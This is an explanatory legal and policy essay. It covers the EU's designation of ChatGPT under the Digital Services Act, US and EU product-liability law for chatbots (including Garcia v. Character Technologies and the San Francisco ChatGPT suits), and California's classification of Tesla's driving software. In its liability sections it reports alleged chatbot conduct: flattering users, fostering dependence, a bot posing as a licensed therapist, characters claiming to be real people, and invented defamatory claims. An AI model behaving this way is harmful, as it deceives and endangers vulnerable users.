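The idea of designating ChatGPT as a search engine is almost as old as ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine recall in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that they explored ways to designate it in a 2023 paper, when OpenAI was about to give the chatbot web access. The Commission had made its first designations that April, covering 17 platforms and two search engines, Google Search and Bing.

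OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024 and has since published counts of its users in the EU. An early count was 11.2 million, and the next was just below the Digital Services Act's threshold, according to Search Engine Land.

| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million |
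| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million |

OpenAI published the figure of 120.4 million on 22 October 2025, and the Commission designated ChatGPT 313 days later. The six-month average must have passed the threshold of 45 million between the end of March and the end of September 2025. The stricter duties begin in January 2027, so ChatGPT will have spent between 15 and 21 months above the threshold without them.

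News outlets gave different dates for the start of these duties. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the end of November, while *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (PPC Land, 2026) gave the end of December. The European Commission's press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". The November date is a month too early, and the December date is nearly right, because four months from 31 August ends on 31 December. However, the period runs from the day the Commission notifies the company.

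Uncertainty about ChatGPT's legal category explains at least some of the delay. OpenAI had supplied the user numbers itself, and nobody seriously doubted them. In October 2025 the Commission said it was assessing whether it needed "further clarifications", according to *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025). In December members of the European Parliament asked whether ChatGPT's search and chat functions were one service or two, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, then said she aimed to finish by the end of March 2026, a target the Commission missed by five months.

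Stieffatre's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* reported that by early February a Commission source was already saying that ChatGPT "is like a search engine", because it can direct people to websites. It is unclear why the decision took almost seven more months. The delay looks like a mild case of regulatory paralysis, because ChatGPT was not exempt in the meantime. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, both the Commission and OpenAI had treated it as having a search engine's general duties since 2024.

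### Whether a composed answer is a search result

When ChatGPT searches the web, it finds pages relevant to a question and reports what they contain, usually with links. Lorente and Gardhouse consider this essentially the same task that Google performs. Article 3(j) allows results in any format, so a paragraph should qualify as well as a list of links. Google and Bing also now show AI-written summaries with their results and are plainly still search engines.

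ChatGPT's search still fits the definition even though some websites block it. Lorente and Gardhouse point out that publishers can also block Google, which indexes only a fraction of the web, and that the words "in principle" in the definition allow for such limits. They also cite the introductory text of the EU's AI Act, which describes how a chatbot might provide a search engine by searching all websites and combining what it finds into one answer.

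Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that excluding ChatGPT from the law's strictest tier because of how it presents results would "privilege form over function", since the tier exists to control risks to society from services that many people rely on for information.

The objections start from the Act's wording. Joan Barata, a visiting law professor in Porto, told Jahangir that the DSA applies only to intermediary services, and that ChatGPT does not seem to be a conduit, a cache or a host. He also thought only some of its features were search in the strict sense, and wanted to distinguish tools that help people search from those that deliver elaborate answers. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University, writing in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, stresses that the law assumes an intermediary is neutral towards content that other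 people produce, whereas a chatbot writes most of its own output.

The "any format" wording deals well with the complaint that ChatGPT returns paragraphs, but less well with Bassini's point. Suppose someone asks which nearby pharmacies open on Sunday. If ChatGPT summarises three pharmacies' websites, it has arguably done a search engine's job. If it also gives opening hours that appear on none of those sites, no third party produced that part of the answer, and it is hard to describe OpenAI as an intermediary for it.

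Another objection comes from the rule for counting users. Article 3(q) counts people who submit a query and then see information that the search engine has indexed, meaning catalogued in advance. ChatGPT's web search meets this condition fairly easily, because it relies partly on outside search providers that keep indexes. Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it answers without the web, since training stores much of the internet's content in the model in a form that works much like an index. This stretches the definition too far, because a model that answers from its training alone doesn't search any websites.

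The Commission's reasoning is brief and does not depend on this argument. The Commission describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it is a "hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". According to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026), OpenAI did not contest this. Amazon and Zalando, by contrast, both challenged their designations, as Pinsent Masons notes. If OpenAI does not challenge its own, the first company to test the Commission's reading in court may be the maker of another chatbot with web search.

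The main alternative was to call ChatGPT an online platform. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that this could have helped OpenAI, because platform law generally protects a company from liability for what its users upload. The label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers were someone else's material. It might have helped OpenAI less than Stan suggests, since a court could accept the label and still find that no user had uploaded the answers.

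Lorente and Gardhouse wanted the Commission to recognise ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform, partly because customers can build their own versions of it and offer them to others. The Commission's announcement does not mention these versions, hundreds of which present themselves as health professionals.

### Conversations that involve no search

All the figures in the table count users of ChatGPT's search feature. Euronews (2025) reported that the October figure covered search and "not ChatGPT use as a whole". Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searched the web for 46% of queries, which would mean it answered more than half without searching.

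Stan, relying on reporting by Politico, gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election and then discusses whom to vote for. The DSA should apply to the request for names but may not apply to the discussion, even though the discussion could mislead a voter just as badly.

The Commission had dealt with hybrid services before. In January 2026 it designated WhatsApp as a very large platform because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to the public, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026). The designation did not cover private messaging. WhatsApp had announced in 2025 that it had reached the threshold, but the Commission then had to separate people who used Channels from those who only sent private messages, as Agence Europe's *WhatsApp named 26th Very Large Online Platform by DSA*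 explains. Hybrid services can therefore cause delay even when no AI is involved. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that the Commission similarly designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messages.

The comparison between WhatsApp and ChatGPT is imperfect. A WhatsApp user knows whether she is writing to her sister or reading a public channel. ChatGPT automatically determines when to search, so a single conversation can cross the boundary between search and ordinary chat several times without the user noticing. For example, a woman might ask about the side effects of her antidepressant and get an answer drawn from health websites, then ask whether to stop taking it and get an answer from the model alone. The good reason for keeping regulators out of messages between two people also applies less strongly to messages written by a company's own software.

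Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a way to cover both of her questions. Article 34 requires a very large service to assess risks from its design and functioning and from "related systems", and they think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system. In its press release, the Commission claims the power to investigate "any related system", but only "where applicable", which leaves open whether the chat function counts.

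Even if the argument fails, OpenAI has to examine the model's training and design because, as Vermeulen and Lemoine point out, they affect the quality of what people find through search. The same model writes both kinds of answer, so a safeguard that OpenAI built into it for search would probably improve its other answers too. But OpenAI could meet a narrow duty with narrower measures, such as better checks on the links ChatGPT cites, which would not improve the answer to the woman's second question.

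If only search users count, the rule could leave a larger gap in oversight. A companion chatbot with no web search could have 100 million users in the EU and still not qualify as a very large search engine. It would fall outside the Digital Services Act's strictest tier for much the same reason that private conversations fall outside Britain's Online Safety Act.

### Duties written for search results and feeds

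From January 2027 OpenAI must:

- assess the risks its service creates, each year and before it launches any feature likely to affect them critically
- reduce those risks, if necessary by changing the product's design
- submit to a yearly audit by an independent firm, which OpenAI selects
- give approved researchers access to internal data
- publish a record of the advertisements it shows
- offer at least one way of recommending content that does not rely on profiling the user
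- report on its content moderation twice a year

The assessments cover risks such as illegal content and harm to minors, elections, fundamental rights, public security and people's physical and mental well-being. Lemoine told Jahangir that companies that did not plan for them might launch new features more slowly in Europe.

These duties suit some harms well. If ChatGPT summarises news articles so fully that readers stop visiting newspapers' websites, the problem is much the same as with Google's AI summaries. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research group, is already using the DSA's data access rules to study Google's summaries. Researchers will be able to ask OpenAI for similar data, a right the AI Act does not give them. Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam, told Jahangir that this right might extend to training data or the model itself if researchers could not identify a risk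 without them.

Emotional dependence fits less well. The Act's list of risks includes mental well-being, and Bassini thinks the Commission could require emergency measures in ChatGPT for users in immediate danger. But a lonely person who talks to ChatGPT every night may never trigger a web search, so the designation may not cover the conversations that cause the harm.

False statements by ChatGPT are also hard to remove permanently. A search engine can remove an illegal page from its results, and a social network can delete a post. If ChatGPT invents a criminal conviction for a local teacher, OpenAI can delete that answer, but the model may produce the same claim for the next person who asks. To prevent that, OpenAI has to change how the system behaves, which is harder for outsiders to check than a deletion. Barata noted in 2025 that a chatbot's content policies are often built into the technology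 instead of written as rules.

The duty to offer recommendations without profiling is designed for services that rank items for their users, such as video apps. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that OpenAI might comply by letting users turn off ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. With memory off, the chatbot would still adapt its answers to what a user has said in the current conversation, which may include their job, illness and politics. It is unclear what an answer without profiling would look like halfway through such a conversation.

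Advertising raises a more immediate problem, because OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT across 31 markets a week before the designation. Advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations in which they want their ads to appear. A public record of these hints would show whether a company had asked to advertise in conversations about symptoms or a failing relationship. But the DSA requires disclosure of the criteria for targeting "particular groups" of users, and Olaizola Rosenblat thinks OpenAI might say it targets conversations, not groups.

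The Commission will have to settle such questions through supervision, and its record suggests this will be slow. It designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings that October and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks from illegal products, according to PPC Land. On the same timetable, a first fine over ChatGPT would come in the summer of 2028, almost three years after OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT had passed the threshold.

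## Chatbots as products or services in injury lawsuits

People harmed by a chatbot can sue its maker even if no regulator ever reviewed the chatbot. They usually have an easier case if the law treats the chatbot as a product rather than a service. American judges have begun to decide which category applies one lawsuit at a time, the EU has decided it in legislation, and Britain is consulting on it.

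### One poisoning, two kinds of claim

Suppose a man out walking photographs a mushroom and asks a foraging app whether he can eat it. The app's chatbot identifies it as a chanterelle. It is actually a deadly webcap, which destroys his kidneys. Under the usual American rules, what he has to prove depends on what the app is:

| Point to prove | If he sues over a defective product | If he sues over a careless service |
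|---|---|---|
| Category | The app is a product | None |
| What went wrong | The app was defective when the company supplied it, for example because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect | The company owed him a duty of care and took less care than a reasonable company would |
| Cause | The defect led to the poisoning | The carelessness led to the poisoning |
| Harm | Kidney failure | Kidney failure |

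If the company had tested the app on thousands of photographs and paid an expert to check the results, the man would probably lose a claim based on carelessness. He could still win under strict liability, because the court would judge the app rather than the company's efforts. He could also sue the supplier of a defective component, possibly the firm that trained the underlying AI model. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) points out that courts have also awarded punitive damages in some product cases.

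The difference is often smaller in practice. Many states treat a design as defective only if the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless. Lawyers therefore tend to claim both strict liability and negligence. For example, the complaint in Edelson PC's *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) lists strict liability for a design defect and for failure to warn, along with several kinds of negligence.

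### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took the facts from her complaint, which it had to assume was true at that stage.

Sewell was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to *Game of Thrones* characters, but also to a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed therapist. Within months he felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters. He became withdrawn and left his school's basketball team. His real therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with that character.

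The defendants argued that strict liability could not apply because Character.AI was a service. They had some support in the legal guide that Florida's courts follow, which does not define a product and gives only tangible examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts had also generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, including in lawsuits over violence blamed on video games.

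But a Florida court had decided in 2022 that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product. Someone hit by a Lyft driver had claimed that the app's design distracted the driver. The claim was about how the app worked, and no idea or opinion in the app had caused the crash.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway made a similar distinction. She held that Character.AI was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. Garcia complained about the app's design, including its lack of age checks, its characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to block indecent content. Garcia also complained about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Conway reasoned that even if the conversations harmed Sewell, the alleged design defects had made them possible.

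This reasoning could greatly help claimants, because almost everything a chatbot writes depends on a design choice. It also leaves the boundary uncertain. For example, Garcia complained about mannerisms such as stuttering and filler like "Uhm", which are design choices that a user encounters only as words.

The man who ate the webcap would therefore do better to complain that the app gave a confident answer from one photograph without asking to see the mushroom's gills. If he complained only that the word "chanterelle" was wrong, the company could cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). In that case, a federal appeals court applying California law rejected a product liability claim from two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The judges contrasted the book with pilots' charts, which other courts had treated as products because they are technical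 tools, but a chatbot that identifies photographs resembles both the book and the charts.

### The speech defence and the settlement

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but said it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech.

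The company compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has held are protected speech. Conway wanted to know how the two were alike, since the Court had protected games because they communicate ideas. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 opinion whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to an AI system. Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She did not rule that it wasn't, so the company could have raised the defence again with more evidence.

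Her ruling on product status was also limited. She decided only that the case could continue, not that the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death, and no other court has to follow a trial judge's ruling. An appeal might have produced a more authoritative decision, but the court refused in July 2025 to allow an early appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The parties settled in January 2026, before trial.

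Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* decided. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* treats it as a change in the law, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* says it extends to AI an approach that courts had developed for social media. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a briefing for AI companies, describes the product question as having "remained open". That is a fair description of the law in the rest of the country, but it understates Conway's order, which states that Character.AI is a product for some of Garcia's claims.

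### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The same question arises in a larger group of lawsuits against OpenAI. In November 2025 seven sets of plaintiffs asked a California court to manage eight cases together, arguing that appeals courts had given little guidance on chatbot injuries and that separate judges might rule inconsistently. OpenAI supported the request. Matthew Raine, who was suing over the death of his teenage son, and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the cases, opposed it.

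On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California ordered that twelve cases be coordinated under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. That title does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. Murphy also paused the cases until a new judge took charge of them. During the pause, OpenAI could not continue any challenge to whether the claims were legally sound, so the order also delayed the argument over whether ChatGPT is a product.

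The plaintiffs mostly frame their complaints as design complaints, which fits the distinction in *Garcia*. They say OpenAI built ChatGPT to remember intimate details, imitate empathy, flatter users, prolong conversations and be available at all hours. Raine argues that the chatbot was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

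On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* still described the families as finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, brought one of the newer suits, which was among three that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October.

Coordination has not put every case in front of one judge. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after conversations with ChatGPT. A state court case concerns his mother's death, while his own estate is suing in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to pause the estate's case in April 2026. Both cases include strict liability claims, so the two courts could disagree about whether the same chatbot is a product.

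OpenAI has told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The company made this argument in defending three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. In the Illinois case about unlicensed legal practice, it also argues that ChatGPT is not a person. The two positions are compatible because product liability and licensing laws apply different tests. But if both succeeded, an injured user would have to rely mainly on negligence.

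In a case about another suicide, Google argues more narrowly that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). This argument has some force against a claim about one particular answer, which the program might never give again, but much less against a claim about a missing age check, which affects every conversation.

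### Software under the new EU directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Article 4 expressly defines software as a product, whether the customer downloads it, uses it over the internet or pays for it by subscription. Character.AI's argument that it provides a service would therefore probably fail under the directive. The directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

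Under the directive, a maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, as long as the cause was within its control. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning.

Updates may also determine which law applies. Products supplied before the cut-off in December 2026 stay under the old directive of 1985, and ChatGPT was on sale long before then. But the new directive's introductory text treats a product substantially modified by an update as newly supplied on the date of the update. A new underlying model could well count as a substantial modification, but a small correction probably would not.

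Pure information is not a product under the directive, whose introductory text gives the contents of e-books and media files, and bare source code, as examples. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

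The foraging app's answer closely resembles the horseradish advice, since both are mistaken information that somebody acted on. But the better reading is probably that the company is liable if its software identifies mushrooms badly. Otherwise the exclusion would cover most of what chatbots do, even though lawmakers deliberately included AI software. Courts will not have to settle the point until people bring claims over products sold under the new rules.

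Claimants can recover for psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so depression could count but loneliness or dependence on a chatbot might not. The directive makes some claims easier to prove by letting courts order the company to disclose evidence and sometimes presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the claimant to explain. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims involving AI easier, so claimants now have more to gain from having a chatbot classed as a product.

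Arnold & Porter's *Is Change on the Horizon for the UK Product Liability Regime* notes that member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country is late, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. National judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, so for a time the same app might carry different liability in neighbouring countries.

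### Tangible products in Britain

Britain's strict liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, implemented the EU's old directive and still applies to physical products, according to Pinsent Masons. In Britain, the man with the foraging app would probably have to prove carelessness.

The UK Parliament passed the Product Regulation and Metrology Act in July 2025, which lets ministers set product requirements. Jones Day's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill Receives Royal Assent* (2025) explains that the Act defines a product as a tangible item. Section 2 of the Act, *Product requirements*, allows rules about a product's components "whether tangible or intangible". Ministers can therefore use the Act to regulate the chatbot software inside a talking doll, but not the same chatbot on a website.

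The government raised reform of liability law in a 2023 consultation, which Freshfields' *UK product liability reform* (2025) calls a "false start". In 2025 the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, took up the question. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describe the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI.

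The Law Commission's *Product liability*, a consultation open until 14 January 2027, provisionally proposes a definition of "product" that includes software and AI systems, whether a company supplies them digitally or on a physical medium. The definition would also include the design features of social media and other online platforms. That resembles the distinction in *Garcia* and is more explicit about platforms than the EU directive. But the Commission can only recommend a change, which ministers would have to accept and Parliament would have to pass.

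### Three definitions for one chatbot

Even if Parliament adopts the proposal, it will change who can get compensation, not which products need testing or who can stop their sale. Suppose the foraging company also sells a handheld scanner that runs the same chatbot as its website. British law would treat them differently:

| Question | Handheld scanner | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Could rules under the 2025 Act require tests before sale? | Yes, including tests of its software | No |
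| Could an authority take it off the market? | Yes, under product safety law | Unclear under product safety law; Ofcom could seek a block in serious cases if the Online Safety Act applied |
| Does strict liability apply now? | Yes | Probably not |
| Would it apply under the Law Commission's proposal? | Yes | Yes |

Unless ministers used their new power to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act, the website's category under that Act would depend on functions such as web search and sharing, which have little to do with mushrooms. After the reform, the man could win compensation for a defect in the website that no product regulator had been able to test for.

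The United States has a similar mismatch. Conway could treat Character.AI as a product because of how it worked, whereas the FDA's authority over a chatbot depends on whether its maker intends a medical use. A company can therefore owe compensation for a defective product that it never had to submit for review. This may be reasonable, since testing every program before sale would cost much more than compensating the people whom a few programs injure. But a ruling that a chatbot is a product does not mean that anyone has checked it.

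### Lawsuits as a substitute for regulation

Courts can act without waiting for a legislature to define a category, which is the best argument for relying on them. Conway decided how to treat Character.AI seven months after Garcia sued. She also let the negligence claim continue, because the company had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that it could control. That part of her ruling did not depend on the app being a product.

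Other claims also don't depend on whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Garcia's claim that characters misled users by insisting they were real people survived under Florida's consumer protection law. In July 2026 a Delaware court let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a defamation suit over false statements by Google's chatbot, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

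Lawsuits may also change products before anyone wins. In November 2025, while Garcia's case was pending, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators and politicians were also pressing the company, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed.

But Sewell had been dead for almost fifteen months when Conway ruled. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for twelve-year-olds. A regulator with power over the app could have asked about age checks before he downloaded it. Lawsuits also work best for severe injuries with a clear record of what happened. Few lawyers would take the case of a teenager who spent two lonely years talking to a chatbot, though the teenager may be worse off for it.

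Settlements limit what other companies learn. Garcia's settlement spared her family the risk of losing at trial and spared the defendants a judgment that other families could have cited. It left no finding on which features were defective, so makers of other companion chatbots have no ruling to use as a guide to safe design. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early victories like Garcia's may offer "false hope". He also thinks such suits could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Neither outcome would give makers usable safety standards.

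Public officials can seek orders that protect all of a company's users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 in coordinated but separate cases. Many of their claims resemble those that Meta settled in August. A settlement with the states could require changes to ChatGPT, but it would bind only OpenAI and might leave open whether a chatbot is a product.

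If an appeals court accepted the speech defence and decided that a chatbot's words are protected speech, claims about what it told a user would become much harder to win, whether or not the chatbot counted as a product. Claims about age checks would probably be less affected, because a maker can check a user's age without changing what the chatbot says to adults. Makers would then have a stronger legal reason to keep children out than to make conversations safer for adults.

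## Tesla's driving software and the definition of an autonomous vehicle

California requires special permits and detailed reports for autonomous vehicles. Tesla's driving software, called Full Self-Driving (FSD), can steer, brake, change lanes and follow a route across a city, but the person in the driver's seat has to watch the road the whole time. For that reason, California treats a Tesla using FSD as an ordinary car rather than an autonomous vehicle.

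### The SAE levels

SAE International, a society of engineers, publishes the scale of driving automation that most of the industry uses.

| Level | What the system does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or steps in briefly, as emergency braking does | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment |
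| 3 | Drives itself in limited conditions | Stay in the driver's seat and take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives itself within a set area or set conditions | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | Nothing |

California's Vehicle Code excludes cars from its definition of autonomous vehicles if their systems cannot drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator", in a passage that Tesla (2026) quoted to the state. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) therefore issues autonomous vehicle permits only from Level 3, the first level at which the human may stop monitoring. This boundary has a sensible basis. From Level 3, the software has to notice a child stepping into the road, which is the licensed driver's job at Level 2, so the state wants evidence about the software.

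Whether a system is Level 2 or Level 3 depends on whether the driver must supervise it, not on how much of the driving the software does. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which the DMV approved for sale to private buyers, is Level 3 even though it works only in slow traffic on some freeways. A Tesla may cross San Francisco without its driver touching the wheel and still be Level 2, because the driver must supervise. Under SAE's standard, the manufacturer assigns the level itself, based on what it designed the feature to do.

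### The DMV's 2022 review

Tesla told the DMV in a letter that FSD was a Level 2 feature. Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on the law of automated driving, argued in *California's AV testing rules apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (Robohub, 2022) that this was only half right. He distinguished a system's functional level, what its developer thinks it can do now, from its aspirational level, what the developer hopes it will eventually do. He wrote that FSD was functionally driver assistance but aspirationally an automated driving system.

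His legal argument starts with California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a human driver on board. The human is there because these vehicles all need supervision, so if needing supervision exempted a car from the law, the rules would cover nothing. He therefore reads the law as covering systems that can drive without a human but can't yet do so safely. He compares such a system, admittedly imperfectly, to a child who is able to drive a car.

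Tesla's conduct in 2022 looked a lot like testing. It called the software a beta and warned the customers it had selected that FSD might "do the wrong thing at the worst time". Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company could not test every configuration internally, "hence public beta". California law lets a manufacturer designate non-employees as test drivers, so customers could qualify.

The DMV had a precedent in Uber, which put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets in December 2016 and argued that they needed no testing permit because a person was monitoring them. The DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars within about a week. Walker Smith thought at the time that Tesla's Autopilot was a less clear case, since Tesla did not then call its cars self-driving and its customers were driving mainly to get somewhere.

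In January 2022 the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering whether FSD came under the autonomous vehicle rules. It cited recent software updates, videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and the views of outside experts, according to Shekhawat and Kalia's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). If the DMV had decided the cars were autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose every crash on public roads, including those under manual control, and data on when the system disengaged.

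The DMV does not appear to have announced a result in the almost five years since, and Tesla has in practice kept its label. In its August 2025 *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Policies, Processes, and Rules*, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services, still described Level 2 cars as neither needing nor eligible for a DMV autonomous permit. The DMV may have quietly concluded that Tesla was right, or it may have put off a difficult decision. Only the second would be regulatory paralysis, and the public record does not show which happened.

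### Whether supervised driving is a test

Tesla answers arguments like Walker Smith's by saying that FSD is accurately classified as Level 2. Tesla (2025) told the CPUC that FSD does not make a car autonomous, because the driver is responsible for monitoring the road and intervening. It named more than a dozen other manufacturers that sell Level 2 systems, which anyone in California may use without a permit.

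A category based on a company's plans would be awkward to apply. Ford sells a Level 2 system called BlueCruise and has said it plans to offer Level 3. It would be odd if that announcement turned every Ford owner using BlueCruise into a test driver. A company could also avoid the category by not disclosing its plans.

But identifying who is responsible doesn't show how well the software drives. Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with its Autopilot technology, including FSD, compared with a national average of one every 702,000 miles. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the cars, roads and ways of counting crashes differ. Tesla's figure also measures the software and the driver together, so a good record could partly reflect drivers who caught the software's mistakes. Data on how often drivers had to correct the software would help separate the two,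 and was among the information at stake in the DMV's review.

Drivers may also supervise the software less closely as it improves, much as clinicians may stop checking an AI scribe's notes. Tesla's system warns inattentive drivers and eventually disengages for the rest of the journey. These measures help, but they show that Tesla, too, considers inattention a risk.

Walker Smith's reading seems most persuasive when a company runs a fleet with its own drivers while preparing a driverless service. It fits privately owned cars less well, because the DMV could hardly approve and supervise every owner as a test driver, although it might reasonably want the manufacturer's data. SAE has moved closer to Walker Smith's position. In later versions of its standard, it says that "it is incorrect to classify" an automated feature as driver assistance merely because road tests require supervision. Walker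 Smith acknowledged that the DMV's regulations at the time referred to an older version without that passage.

### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability"

The DMV reached a clear decision about the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised both and described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". A customer who read this would have expected much more than the Level 2 feature Tesla described to the DMV.

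California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that on 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative law judge's finding that Tesla's use of both names was misleading and broke state law. The judge wrote that Tesla had followed a "long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing*. Tesla had argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016.

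The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla had already switched to the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In January 2026 it discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. By 17 February it had stopped using the name in its Californian marketing, avoiding the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

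The case depended on the cars not being autonomous. The DMV said they could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla published the advertisements and "cannot now". In California, a maker's claim that a car drives itself does not make the car autonomous, although a maker's claims can make an AI scribe a medical device. Tesla could therefore advertise something close to autonomy for years without the duties of an autonomous vehicle company, and the remedy changed the wording of the advertisements but added none of those duties.

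Almost five years passed between the advertisements of May 2021 and the correction. The DMV began investigating in 2021 but did not file formal accusations until November 2023, and the hearing took place in July 2025. The delay came mostly from slow enforcement. An unclear category explains little of it, because Tesla and the DMV agreed that the cars needed a driver.

### A robotaxi with a limousine permit

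Tesla started a paid ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area in July 2025. Customers book through Tesla's app, and a Tesla driver sits behind the wheel. By the end of October, the service had completed more than 40,000 rides, almost all of which used FSD at some point.

The service runs on a charter-party carrier permit, the kind a limousine company holds. A CPUC official, Pat Tsen, said on a podcast in March 2026 that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service", according to EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms*. She compared the service to an Uber driver who uses FSD. Under the CPUC's rules the person at the wheel is the driver, yet Tesla's app has called that person a "safety driver", the usual term for someone who supervises an autonomous vehicle during testing.

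Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the same area, has many more duties:

| Requirement | Waymo | Tesla's Bay Area service |
|---|---|---|
| DMV autonomous vehicle permit | Yes | No |
| CPUC permission | Charter permit plus autonomous vehicle authorisation | Charter permit |
| Reports to the CPUC's autonomous vehicle programme | Trip locations, mileage, collisions and stoppages | None |
| Federal crash reports | Yes | Yes, under the terms for Level 2 |
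| Federal defect investigations and recalls | Yes | Yes |

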